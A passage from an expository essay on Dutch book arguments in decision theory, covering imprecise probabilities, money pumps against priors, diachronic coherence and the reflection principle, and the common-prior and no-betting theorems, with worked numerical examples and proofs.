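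She is then safe from a sure loss if and only if at least one probability distribution gives every event a probability between its lower and upper prices. Usually many distributions do, so her prices correspond to a set of them. The statistician Peter Walley built a theory on such prices in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In a version from finance, which Maggis quotes, a market offers no arbitrage if and only if, under some distribution, the expected discounted payoff of every asset lies between its bid and ask prices.

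The proof resembles that of de Finetti's theorem, but the stakes can no longer be negative, because a bookie cannot turn a purchase into a sale at the same price. Each deal Anne offers, whether buying or selling, gets its own column. Each distribution over the states then gives a list of her expected gains from the deals, and these lists form a closed, bounded convex set. If one of them has no negative entry, the distribution that produced it lies within all her prices. If every one has a negative entry, the set is disjoint from the set of all lists without negative entries, and a hyperplane strongly separates the two. Its coefficients cannot be negative, because otherwise some list in the second set with a very large entry would lie on the wrong side. The bookie can therefore use them as stakes, and Anne then loses at every state.

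In the example, suppose Anne lowers each buying price by w and raises each selling price by w. The package that cost her 1.1 now costs 1.1 − 3w. Once w reaches 1/30, the package costs at most 1, and the sure loss is gone. If w is 0.05, many distributions fit her prices, including (0.2, 0.35, 0.45, 0).

Someone whose prices rule out a sure loss may still offer less for a ticket than her other prices commit her to paying. Suppose Anne trades A at 0.6 and B at 0.7 in both directions, but will pay no more than 0.1 for "A and B" and will sell it for no less than 0.9. Any distribution that gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.7 lies within these prices, so nobody can guarantee a profit against her. Yet she is willing to buy both the A ticket and the B ticket for a total of 1.3, which never leaves her better off than paying 0.3 for "A and B", so her other prices already commit her to paying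 0.3 for "A and B". Walley reserves the word "coherent" for prices that reflect all such commitments.

### From exploitable to irrational

Everyone in the philosophical dispute accepts the theorem. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, sets out the two premises that, together with the theorem, imply that rational degrees of belief are probabilities. One, which he calls Ramsey's Thesis, ties beliefs to prices: someone with degree of belief 0.6 in rain should pay anything below 60 pence for a ticket worth a pound if it rains. The other is that beliefs are irrational if they require choices that are certain to leave the believer worse off than some alternative would.

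Hájek adds to the complaint that Anne need never bet with a bookie by comparing her risk of loss with the threat of a painful death in Venice. Staying away from Venice avoids that danger, but this alone is no reason to stay away.

The best reply is that betting prices that break the laws of probability are inconsistent, whether or not they lead to losses. Ramsey wrote that if someone broke these laws, her choices would depend on the precise form in which the options came to her, "which would be absurd". On a reading that Brian Skyrms made prominent, the Dutch book only illustrates this fault. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving the same thing two different values at the same time. A bookie exploits it by selling at the higher value and buying back at the lower one.

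Anne's original prices illustrate his point. A ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay the same in every state as a ticket on "A or B" and a ticket on "A and B" together. She values the first pair at 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, but she values the second pair at no more than 1.2, unless she would pay more than 1 for a ticket that can pay at most 1. Valuing the same payoffs differently is a fault even if she never bets.

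Coherence also directly extends ordinary logical consistency, as Mundici (2021) points out. Suppose Anne prices several statements at 1 each. A distribution fits those prices only if all the statements are true at some state. If they cannot all be true, a bookie who sells her one ticket on each always collects more than he pays out.

The weak point in the inconsistency reading is the step from 0.6 and 0.7 to 1.3. It relies on what philosophers call the package principle, that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not all four on both. In Hájek's example, he is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so buying the Labour ticket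 makes the other ticket worth less. Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, imagines someone who already holds a large bet that she will buy no more bets that day.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armendt defends the package principle by arguing that values generally do add up in the way the argument needs, and that assuming so is appropriate to the argument's purpose. This seems fair for small bets that do not affect one another. But if two tickets on incompatible events are worth the sum of their prices, and a single ticket on "one or the other" is worth the same as the pair, then additivity follows without any appeal to a sure loss. Someone who doubts that degrees of belief must add up is therefore likely to doubt the package principle too.

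The bus fare raises a related problem, because a dollar is not always worth the same to the person who has it. De Finetti kept the stakes small to avoid this, but Ramsey had already noted that people may not bother with small bets. Stating the payoffs in units of utility removes the difficulty, but utility is usually defined by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Hájek observes that such a proof already supports the laws of probability, so the Dutch book adds little. David Christensen instead considers only "simple agents", who value money alone and value each dollar equally. He argues that incoherent beliefs are defective in these agents and hence in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the simple agent's fault lies in the combination of her beliefs and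 preferences, so it need not carry over to people with other preferences.

Hájek has also pointed out that incoherent prices allow sure gains. If Anne sells A and B and buys "A and B", all at her original prices, she gains at least 0.1 at every state. He calls this a "Czech book" and asks why the possibility of a sure loss should count against her if the possibility of a sure gain does not count in her favour. His repair is to assume that people accept bets at their stated prices or better. Coherent people can then make sure gains too. Someone who prices A at 0.6 and "not A" at 0.4 will buy the two tickets if they are offered at 0.5 and 0.3, and gain 0.2 whatever happens. But no bet that a coherent person accepts has a negative expected gain, so only incoherent people can suffer a sure loss.

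Logical truths raise a different problem. A person who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may reasonably be less than certain of it. She will then accept less than a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the theorem is true, and so is bound to lose money. This may be because she does not know that the ticket must pay, rather than because she values one thing in two ways. Defenders usually answer that coherence is an ideal for someone who knows all of logic. The mathematics also allows a more modest answer, since "every state" means every state on a given list. If the list includes states in which the theorem is false, her price does not expose her to a sure loss.

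The most recent of these objections is that Ramsey's Thesis conflicts with the ordinary theory of choice. Pettigrew credits it to Brian Hedden and illustrates it with Cináed, who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 20 per cent confident that it will not. Under Ramsey's Thesis, he must sell for £65 a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. But if he weighs each outcome by his confidence in it, his expected gain is 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −£8, so he should refuse. Incoherent people who choose in this way may turn down the bets that make up the book.

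In Pettigrew's view, intuition does not settle whether Ramsey's Thesis or expected utility is the right rule. Someone who is 99 per cent confident of both a statement and its negation should surely not pay £98 for a £100 ticket on the statement, though Ramsey's Thesis says she must. Expected utility does badly when Dima and Esther both have zero confidence that it will stay dry, but Dima is 1 per cent confident of rain and Esther is 99 per cent confident. Since neither gives any weight to losing, the rule requires both to pay anything up to £100 for a £100 ticket on rain. Pettigrew therefore suggests that rationality permits following either rule. Incoherent people are then permitted to follow Ramsey's Thesis and accept a sure loss, and he thinks beliefs that permit this are flawed even if they do not require it.

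The rule of maximising expected utility also gives incoherent people conflicting instructions. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cináed has to buy one of two tickets for £4. One pays £10 if it rains, and the other pays £10 if it doesn't. He gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.4. But when he also considers the wind, he gives 0.2 each to rain with and without wind, and 0.3 each to no rain with and without wind. The rain ticket has an expected gain of £2 and the other has none if he uses the two coarse possibilities, but these figures are reversed if he uses the four finer ones. Hedden concludes that beliefs like these are at fault, not the rule. Even without a bookie, Cináed's choice depends on how he describes his options, which is the absurdity Ramsey complained of.

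## One person before and after learning: which priors fit given posteriors

So far Anne has named all her prices at one time. But people change their prices when they learn something, and a bookie can trade with them both before and after. Suppose that a prize is in one of three boxes, and that Anne will soon learn whether it is in box 3. If it is not, she will give box 1 a probability of 0.9 and box 2 a probability of 0.1. Her two types are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Before learning anything, she holds (0.1, 0, 0.9). All three are probability distributions, so a bookie who trades with her only before she learns, or only afterwards, cannot guarantee a profit.

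Even so, the three distributions do not fit together. Anne's priors are the weighted averages of her types, which have the form (0.9w, 0.1w, 1 − w). Box 2 has probability zero only if w = 0, but then box 1 also has probability zero, and Anne gives it 0.1.

The numbers come from Hellman and Pintér, who take a person's types as given and ask which distributions should count as priors for them. They answer that the priors are the distributions that are not money pumps.

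### A sure loss in two trades

The payoff f = (−1, 9, 0) costs Anne 1 if the prize is in box 1 and pays her 9 if it is in box 2. Its expected value is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0 under her first type and 0 under her second, so it is a semi-bet. Its expected value under her starting distribution is −0.1, which makes that distribution a money pump.

A bookie needs two trades to profit from this. Before Anne learns anything, he sells her the reverse payoff, −f, for 0.08. She values it at 0.1, so she expects to gain 0.02. After she learns whether the prize is in box 3, he offers her f plus 0.01. She expects to gain 0.01 whatever she has learned, so she accepts again.

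| Anne's gain | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: pays 0.08 for −f | 0.92 | −9.08 | −0.08 |
| After: takes f and 0.01 | −0.99 | 9.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The first trade alone does not guarantee Anne a loss, since she would be 0.92 better off if the prize were in box 1. The payoffs cancel only if she also makes the second trade, which leaves her with the difference between the two payments. Hellman and Pintér nevertheless present the first trade alone as a Dutch book, because Anne will expect a loss from −f once she has her information.

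The same method works with any money pump. If a semi-bet has an expected value of −d under a person's starting distribution, she will pay any price below d for its reverse. Later she will accept the semi-bet itself for any sweetener, however small. As long as the price exceeds the sweetener, she loses the difference at every state.

### The theorem

Hellman and Pintér call a distribution disintegrable if it satisfies a version of the law of total probability. For every event E and every cell, the probability that E happens inside the cell must equal the probability of the cell times the probability that the person's type there gives to E. Anne's starting distribution gives 0.1 to the cell containing boxes 1 and 2, and her type there gives 0.9 to box 1. Her starting distribution should therefore give box 1 a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but it gives 0.1. The disintegrable distributions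 are exactly the weighted averages of the types, by the same argument that showed those averages to be the priors in the five-box example.

Their theorem, from 2024, is that with finitely many states every distribution is either disintegrable or a money pump, and never both.

It is easy to show that a distribution cannot both be disintegrable and admit a money pump, because a payoff on which no type expects a loss cannot have a negative expected value under an average of the types. The printed proof gives this argument twice, once starting from a disintegrable distribution and once from a money pump, but never shows that one of the two must hold for every distribution. Hellman and Pintér describe the missing argument in a sentence of their later paper, and writing it out takes only a few lines.

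Suppose p is not an average of the types. There are finitely many types, so their convex hull is closed and bounded, and p lies outside it. Strong separation then gives a list y and a number c such that y·t ≥ c for every type t, while y·p < c. Let f be y with c subtracted from every entry. The entries of a probability distribution sum to 1, so this lowers every expected value by c. Therefore f·t ≥ 0 for every type t and f·p < 0, so p is a money pump.

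The nearest-point method finds such an f in Anne's case. The weighted average of her types nearest to her starting distribution, (0.1, 0, 0.9), puts a weight of 19/182 on the first type and the rest on the second. Subtracting the starting distribution from that average and multiplying by 182 gives y = (−1.1, 1.9, −0.8). The expected value of y is −0.8 under both types and −0.83 under her starting distribution. Adding 0.8 to each entry of y gives (−0.3, 2.7, 0), which is 0.3 times the payoff f.

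A person whose starting distribution is an average of her types is safe from all such schemes. She accepts an early trade only if it has no expected loss under that distribution, and a later one only if it has no expected loss under her type at that point. Because the starting distribution is an average of the types, the later trade also has no expected loss under it, even if the bookie varies his offer with what she learns. The two trades together therefore have an expected value of at least zero and cannot lose money in every state.

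### Why checking each event is not enough

A more obvious test for a prior is to check that it gives no event a probability higher than every type does, or lower than every type does. It would be odd for Anne to think rain 50 per cent likely if she knew that tomorrow she would think it at most 20 per cent likely whatever she learned. Hellman and Pintér call a distribution that passes this test conglomerable, adapting a term of de Finetti's. Anne's starting distribution passes for every event:

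| The prize is in | First type | Second type | Starting distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Box 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Box 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Box 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Box 1 or 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Box 2 or 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

And yet she loses 0.07 wherever the prize is.

If we plot the probability of box 1 on the horizontal axis and that of box 2 on the vertical axis, the conglomerable distributions fill a rectangle 0.9 wide and 0.1 high. Anne's two types are at opposite corners, and her priors are the diagonal between them. Her starting distribution lies on the bottom edge. Every point of the rectangle off the diagonal passes the conglomerability test but leaves her open to a sure loss.

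The test protects her against a bookie who buys a ticket on one event and later sells the same ticket back. The payoff f combines two tickets, selling one on box 1 for every nine it buys on box 2, and no check on single events covers that combination. If we apply the test to the expected value of every payoff, the gap closes. Both types value f at 0, so a prior would have to value it at 0 as well. By the theorem, a distribution that passes for every payoff is disintegrable. Lester Dubins proved in 1975 that conglomerability and disintegrability are equivalent in the classical setting, where the prior comes first, but Hellman and Pintér's example shows that the version for events alone is weaker. (With infinitely many states and merely finitely additive probabilities, even a distribution that yields the types by conditioning can fail the test.)

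### The argument for conditioning

Philosophers usually take the starting distribution as given and ask what a person should believe after learning something. Bayesians say she should condition on what she learned. Anne's starting distribution gives box 2 no probability, so if she learns that the prize is not in box 3, she should become certain that it is in box 1, but she plans to give box 1 a probability of only 0.9.

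David Lewis devised a Dutch book against plans like hers, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, presents it as three tickets that the bookie sells at her present prices. With Anne's numbers, she pays 0.1 for a ticket worth 1 if the prize is in box 1, 0.9 for one worth 1 if it is in box 3, and 0.01 for one worth 0.1 if it is in box 1 or 2. If she then learns that the prize is not in box 3, the bookie buys the ticket on box 1 back from her for 0.9, her new price. She loses 0.01 in every state. In general, the loss equals the gap between the conditional probability and the new one, times the probability of the evidence.

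Together, Lewis's tickets pay (1.1, 0.1, 1), which is a certain 1 plus one tenth of −f, and buying back the ticket on box 1 gives Anne one tenth of f. So Lewis's book and Hellman and Pintér's money pump are the same scheme at different scales. If the starting distribution is fixed, Hellman and Pintér's theorem implies that conditioning is the only safe way to arrive at a type in any cell with positive probability, while any type is allowed in cells with zero probability.

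The argument applies to someone with a settled plan. Skyrms assumes that Anne's rule for changing her prices is public and that she will make one of finitely many observations, each of which she gives some chance. A bookie who doesn't know how she will respond to the evidence cannot tell which tickets to sell her at the start. Skyrms adds that the argument does not show that a person must have a rule.

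### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued for a principle that doesn't mention evidence. Let p be Anne's present probabilities and p′ her probabilities tomorrow. The reflection principle requires that

p(A given that p′(A) = x) = x,

whenever the condition has positive probability. Anne breaks it. She will give box 1 a probability of 0.9 exactly when the prize is in box 1 or 2, and given that it is in one of those, she now gives box 1 a probability of 1.

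Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, derives this from a broader principle, that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. Applied to the probabilities of events, the principle is the conglomerability test. Van Fraassen also applies it to the expected value of a quantity that is 0 unless p′(A) = x, in which case it is 1 − x if A is true and −x if A is false. Anne is bound to expect 0 from this quantity tomorrow, so she must expect 0 from it today. If x = 0.9 and A is the event that the prize is in box 1, the quantity is (0.1, −0.9, 0), which is again one tenth of −f. Today she expects 0.01 from it, not the required 0.

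Van Fraassen's example of the danger of breaking the principle is a boy called Pierino, who now values a block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value a marble at three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block today and buys them back next year for nine blocks. He ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks.

By 1995, however, van Fraassen no longer wanted to base the argument on trades. A weather forecaster might announce at six in the evening that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, while using a manual that will put it below 20 per cent by morning whatever data arrive overnight. That manual is faulty even if nobody bets on the weather. Similarly, on one reading of ordinary Dutch books, the loss only illustrates an inconsistency.

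Anyone who plans to condition satisfies the reflection principle, by the law of total probability. Van Fraassen does not think rationality requires conditioning, and offers reflection as a weaker requirement for people who change their minds in other ways.

### Seeing the second trade coming

Maher (1992), developing a point of Isaac Levi's in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that someone who foresees the second trade will refuse the first. Anne knows that she will accept f later, so buying −f now means a certain loss of 0.07, while refusing seems to cost nothing. Maher compares the second trade to a tax. A person who thinks rain is as likely as not may turn down an even bet on it because she would have to pay tax on her winnings, so we can't infer her probability for rain from her refusal.

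Suppose she is unsure whether the second offer will come. By her present probabilities, the first trade is worth 0.02 to her and the second costs her 0.09, so she should buy −f if she thinks the chance of a second offer is below 2/9. She may then lose money, but she has taken a risk for a possible gain, which Maher thinks is perfectly rational.

Skyrms replies to Maher that the bookie can make the second offer even if Anne turns down the first, and that she will accept it because by then she will expect to gain. Looking ahead, she expects to lose 0.09 if she refuses −f and 0.07 if she buys it, so she buys it even though she can see that she is certain to lose.

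The bookie also has an incentive to follow through. Suppose he starts with the same distribution as Anne and conditions on what he learns. If the prize is not in box 3, he becomes certain that it is in box 1, where f costs Anne 1, so he will pay her 0.01 to take f. If the prize is in box 3, he has no reason to make the second offer, and he keeps the 0.08. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) uses a similarly persistent exploiter against people with cyclic preferences and shows that foresight doesn't protect them either.

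Skyrms's reply seems right, but it assumes that Anne cannot bind herself in advance. If she could commit today to refusing f tomorrow, nobody could exploit her. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints*, therefore treats all arguments of this kind as conditional advice that a person should meet the constraints if she wants to be able to make her decisions separately. Levi holds instead that only arguments about bets offered at a single time are valid. Gallow also argues that Dutch books over time do not support conditioning.

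### Distrusting one's later opinions

Even if a bookie can exploit Anne, her present beliefs may not be at fault. Maher imagines someone who is sure that she cannot drive safely after ten drinks, and equally sure that after ten drinks she would think she could. Her beliefs violate the reflection principle, but they are plainly sensible. If she were certain that she would have ten drinks tonight, the principle would require her to be certain now that she could drive home safely.

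In another of Maher's examples, a drug makes people certain how a coin will land without making them any better at predicting it. A bookie pays a dollar for a correct call and takes two for a wrong one. A person who obeyed the reflection principle would expect to win a dollar by taking the drug and betting. But her call would be no better than a guess, so she should expect to lose 50 cents.

Van Fraassen defends the principle with a dilemma. If drink or a drug has put a person out of control, what she then says does not express her opinion, and the principle does not apply. If she is still in control, she can commit herself now to changing her mind only for good reasons. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will have that deficiency for five years. The scientist should resolve to be on his guard, as he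 would if someone warned him that he might feel tempted to steal from the departmental cookie fund.

This leaves many cases in the middle, as van Fraassen admits with the example of a diner halfway through a long meal with wine. Forgetting is awkward too, because it is neither a disability nor a lapse of integrity. In William Talbot's example, someone is sure that he ate a croissant this morning and knows that in a year he will think it unlikely. Van Fraassen answers that in a year the person should have an opinion about how often he ate croissants, but none about that particular day. As for commitment, Maher points out that doubting an opinion one may come to hold is more like thinking now that it would be foolish to promise to marry someone than like expecting to break a promise.

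Maher's conclusion is more moderate than his attack on the Dutch book suggests. Other things being equal, *bringing about* a change of opinion that breaks the principle never has a higher expected value than bringing about one that respects it. But other things are not always equal. Suppose a friend has a 90 per cent chance of knowing how the coin will land, but is so persuasive that anyone who asks him ends up certain. Asking him is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and not asking is worth nothing, so it is rational to ask and become overconfident. Skyrms agrees that coherence is not always worth having. Ulysses should not persuade himself today that the Sirens' rocks are safe just to agree with what he will think when he hears them sing.

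### Whether the two arguments stand or fall together

If a Dutch book over time seems to establish reflection, and reflection is false, we may suspect the Dutch book for conditioning too. Several philosophers have looked for a difference between the two. Rachael Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to identify which Dutch books matter, but according to *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, the test demands too much for coherence and misjudges some cases of self-doubt. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts a set of bets as a sign of incoherence only if it would lose money however we interpreted the claims involved. By that standard the Dutch book for reflection fails, and it remains open whether the one for conditioning succeeds. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that people bet on what a sentence means, so reinterpreting the sentence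 changes the bet.

Rescorla's own proposal is to ask what the bookie has to know. Maher illustrates the book for reflection with two bets. The first pays the drinker 2 if she comes to think she can drive safely and is wrong, costs her 2 if she comes to think so and is right, and costs her 1 if she never comes to think so. The second, which the bookie offers only if she has come to think so, pays her 1 if she can drive safely and costs her 3 if she cannot. She therefore loses 1 in every case. But if the bookie mistakes her for sober, he doesn't offer the second bet, and she keeps her 2 when she is wrong about her driving. Her loss is certain only if he can tell without error what she thinks. We also can't assume that she always knows her own opinions. Rescorla describes a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he is not confident of it.

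The book against someone who follows a rule other than conditioning does not need this assumption, because the bookie has to know her rule and what she has learned but never has to detect her opinions. Rescorla therefore concludes that someone who follows such a rule is open to a sure loss, while someone who conditions but breaks the reflection principle is not. This seems the most useful of the proposed distinctions, though Rescorla leaves open whether the loss shows that the other rule is irrational.

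In a type space, Anne is certain of the cell she is in, and her type is the same throughout it, so she always knows her own opinions. Learning her type is therefore the same as learning her cell, and the reflection principle, applied to her whole distribution, is equivalent to disintegrability. If people don't know their own minds this well, type spaces don't describe them accurately, but the theorem still holds.

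Hellman and Pintér also interpret the theorem in a way that avoids the dispute about earlier and later selves. The distribution (0.1, 0, 0.9) could belong to Bob, who has learned nothing about the boxes, and the two types to Anne, who has learned something. A middleman sells Bob −f for 0.08, gives Anne f and 0.01, and keeps 0.07 wherever the prize is. Anne would accept at any state, so Bob learns nothing from hearing that she accepted and has no reason to regret his trade. Neither need have made a mistake.

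## Several people with finitely many states: a common prior or an agreeable bet

A middleman could profit from Anne's types and Bob's starting distribution because the two did not fit together. Now suppose Anne and Bob have both learned something and bet directly with each other. We no longer have a particular distribution to test, so we ask whether any distribution fits everyone's types. By the no-betting theorem, with finitely many states and any number of people, either a common prior or an agreeable bet exists, but not both.

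### Four boxes and no common prior

Hellman and Pintér give an example with four states. A prize is in one of four boxes. Anne learns which pair of boxes contains it, 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, and thinks the two boxes in that pair equally likely. Bob learns whether it is in the pair 1 and 4 or the pair 2 and 3. If it is in 1 or 4, he also thinks the two boxes equally likely. If it is in 2 or 3, he is certain that it is in box 2, although his information does not rule out box 3.

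Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the probabilities that a common prior would give the boxes. Anne's types require p₁ = p₂ and p₃ = p₄, and Bob's require p₁ = p₄ and p₃ = 0. Then p₄ = p₃ = 0, so p₁ = p₄ = 0 and p₂ = p₁ = 0. But the probabilities must sum to 1, so there is no common prior.

There must then be an agreeable bet, and Hellman and Pintér give one in which Anne receives (2, −1, 4, −3) and Bob receives the opposite:

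| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne's payoff | 2 | −1 | 4 | −3 |
| Anne's expected gain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bob's payoff | −2 | 1 | −4 | 3 |
| Bob's expected gain | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

These gains come from Bob's certainty about box 2. He promises Anne 4 if the prize is in box 3, because he is sure he will not have to pay. Since Anne would receive that 4, she can promise Bob 3 if the prize is in box 4. He can then promise her 2 if it is in box 1, and she can promise him 1 if it is in box 2. At each step the person making the promise keeps a little back, so everyone expects a gain at every state.

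### Why a common prior rules out agreeable bets

We can prove this half of the theorem using only averages. Suppose p is a common prior. Anne's expected payoff under p is the average of her expected gains in her cells, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. If she expects a gain in every cell, that average is positive. The same is true of everyone else, so the sum of their expected payoffs under p is positive. But the payoffs sum to zero at every state, so their expected values must also sum to zero, and no agreeable bet can exist.

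The five-box example has a uniform common prior, so Anne's and Bob's average gains cancel. In the bet, Bob pays Anne 3 if the prize is in box 3, and she pays him 1 otherwise. Anne expects to gain 1/3 when she has ruled out boxes 4 and 5, and to lose 1 when she has ruled out the other three. Her average gain is 3/5 × 1/3 − 2/5 × 1 = −1/5, and Bob's is 2/5 × 1 − 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. With a common prior, the average gains from any bet sum to zero, so in some cell somebody expects to lose or break even.

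### Aumann's theorem as a bet on one event

Aumann's agreement theorem is the special case in which the bet is a ticket on a single event. Suppose it is common knowledge that Anne gives an event A probability q₁ and that Bob gives it a lower probability, q₂. If Anne buys from Bob, at a price c between q₂ and q₁, a ticket that pays 1 if A happens, she expects to gain q₁ − c and he expects to gain c − q₂. Because their probabilities are common knowledge, they expect these gains at every state that can be reached from the true one. Those states form a self-contained part of the state space, and on that part the ticket is an agreeable bet. Any common prior must therefore give that part probability zero. Aumann rules out such priors by assuming that every overlap between one of Anne's cells and one of Bob's has positive probability.

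Aumann's own proof doesn't use the ticket. For each of Anne's cells in the self-contained part, the probability that the state is in both A and the cell is q₁ times the probability of the cell. Adding these up over her cells shows that A has probability q₁ given the self-contained part. The same calculation with Bob's cells gives q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

Anne and Bob can share a prior and know each other's probabilities, yet still disagree. In an example of Aumann's, a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. Anne learns whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two, and Bob learns only whether it is in box 4. If the prize is in box 1, Anne gives "box 1 or 4" a probability of 1/2, Bob gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But Bob does not know that Anne knows his, because he cannot rule out box 3. If the prize were there, Anne could not rule out box 4, where Bob would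 be certain of the event. Suppose Bob could sell Anne a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if the event occurs. He would expect to gain 1/15 if he had learned that the prize was not in box 4, but if he had learned that it was, he would refuse to sell because he would lose 0.6.

People can reach common knowledge by talking. In a longer version of Aumann's coin example, Anne and Bob each toss the coin four times. Anne sees three heads and Bob sees one, but neither knows how many times the other tossed. They announce probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for heads on the next toss. Each announcement could also have followed from a single toss, so each person may at first put more weight on their own evidence. But they can revise their probabilities and announce them again, and Aumann concludes that they will continue until their probabilities are equal.

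*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* objects that the usual reasons for accepting the theorem's assumptions support them at most at the actual state. Aumann's model has them hold at every state, which makes them common knowledge. If they hold only at the actual state, the theorem no longer follows. The objection is fair for real disagreements, because a reasonable person may still suspect that others are not reasonable. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) keeps the common prior and gives a quantitative version of the agreement theorem for two people uncertain about a yes-or-no question.

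The converse of the agreement theorem fails if we consider only single events. Hellman and Pintér's four-box example has no common prior, yet none of the sixteen events gets a higher probability from one person than from the other at every state. "Box 2 or 4" comes closest, since Anne always gives it 1/2 and Bob gives it either 1/2 or 1. The converse holds only when we also consider expected values of other quantities. For example, Anne's expected value for the quantity with values (2, −1, 4, −3) is always positive, and Bob's is always negative.

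### Why there is a bet when there is no common prior

For two people, Samet needs only one application of strong separation. Anne's priors form the convex hull of her types, and Bob's form the convex hull of his. Both hulls are closed and bounded. If they have no point in common, there are a list g and a number c such that g's expected value is above c under all of Anne's priors and below c under all of Bob's. Subtracting c from every entry of g gives a list f. Then f has a positive expected value under each of Anne's types, and −f has one under each of Bob's, so paying f to Anne and −f to Bob is an agreeable bet.

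This argument does not extend directly to three people, because each pair of hulls may overlap although no point lies in all three. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes and Carol joins Anne and Bob. Anne learns whether the prize is in box 1, and if it is not, she thinks box 2 twice as likely as box 3. Bob learns whether it is in box 2, and if not, he thinks box 3 twice as likely as box 1. Carol learns whether it is in box 3, and if not, she thinks box 1 twice as likely as box 2. Anne and Bob have the common prior (1/7, 4/7, 2/7), and each of the other pairs has one too. But a common prior for all three would need p₂ = 2p₃, p₃ = 2p₁ and p₁ = 2p₂. These equations give p₂ = 8p₂, so all three probabilities would be zero and could not sum to 1.

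No two of them have an agreeable bet, but all three together do:

| Where the prize is | Anne | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1 | −4 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Box 3 | −4 | 3 | 1 |

Anne gains 1 if the prize is in box 1. Otherwise she expects to gain 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4 = 2/3. Bob and Carol are in the same position with the boxes shifted round.

To prove that such a bet always exists, Samet combines the distributions of all n people into one long list. Let X contain every list that we can make by writing down one prior for each person, side by side. Let Y contain every list that repeats a single distribution n times. A list that belongs to both sets is a common prior written out n times. If there is no common prior, the two sets are disjoint. They are also convex, closed and bounded, so strong separation gives payoffs g₁, …, gₙ and a number c such that

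x₁·g₁ + … + xₙ·gₙ > c > p·g₁ + … + p·gₙ

for every choice of priors xᵢ, one for each person, and every distribution p.

Two adjustments turn these payoffs into a bet. First, subtracting c/n from every entry of every gᵢ lowers both sums by c, so the number between them becomes 0. The right-hand sum is now negative for every p, including each distribution that puts probability 1 on a single state, so the payoffs have a negative total at every state. We then raise some payoffs until the total at every state is zero. This cannot lower anyone's expected value, so the left-hand sum stays positive.

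Only the sum of the expected gains has to be positive, so one person might still expect a loss. Let Lᵢ be the lowest gain that any of person i's types expects. The sum of L₁, …, Lₙ is positive, because the left-hand sum is positive even when everyone has their least favourable type. Side payments that are the same at every state can therefore ensure that each person, whatever their type, expects to gain at least the average of L₁, …, Lₙ. The side payments sum to zero, so the result is an agreeable bet.

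Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in *Sharing Beliefs*, independently proved a similar separation theorem that is easier to picture. If we draw all distributions over the three boxes as a triangle, each person's priors form a segment from one corner to the opposite side. The three segments cross in pairs and enclose a small triangle around the centre. By their theorem, we can choose a point in the middle and draw a line through it for each person, so that all of that person's priors lie on one side of her line. The payoffs that define these three lines sum to zero. Here the uniform distribution can be that point, and each column of the table has an expected value of zero there.

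### The same result from inequalities and games

When Morris proves the theorem by Farkas' lemma, he writes down one inequality for each type, which requires that type not to expect a loss, and one for each state, which prevents the payoffs there from having a positive total. Each inequality has a multiplier. If no bet meets the conditions, the multipliers make up a common prior: those for the states are the probabilities of the states, and those for the types are the probabilities of the types. (His version requires the common prior to give every type positive probability, and such a prior rules out a wider class of bets.)

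The four-box example shows how a single linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, covers both sides of the theorem. Let Anne receive f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄ in the four boxes, with Bob receiving the opposite, and let g be a gain that each of them expects at every state. We want to make g as large as possible, subject to one constraint for each type:

| Type | Constraint | Weight |
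|---|---|---|
| Anne, boxes 1 and 2 | (f₁ + f₂)/2 ≥ g | a₁ |
| Anne, boxes 3 and 4 | (f₃ + f₄)/2 ≥ g | a₂ |
| Bob, boxes 1 and 4 | −(f₁ + f₄)/2 ≥ g | b₁ |
| Bob, boxes 2 and 3 | −f₂ ≥ g | b₂ |

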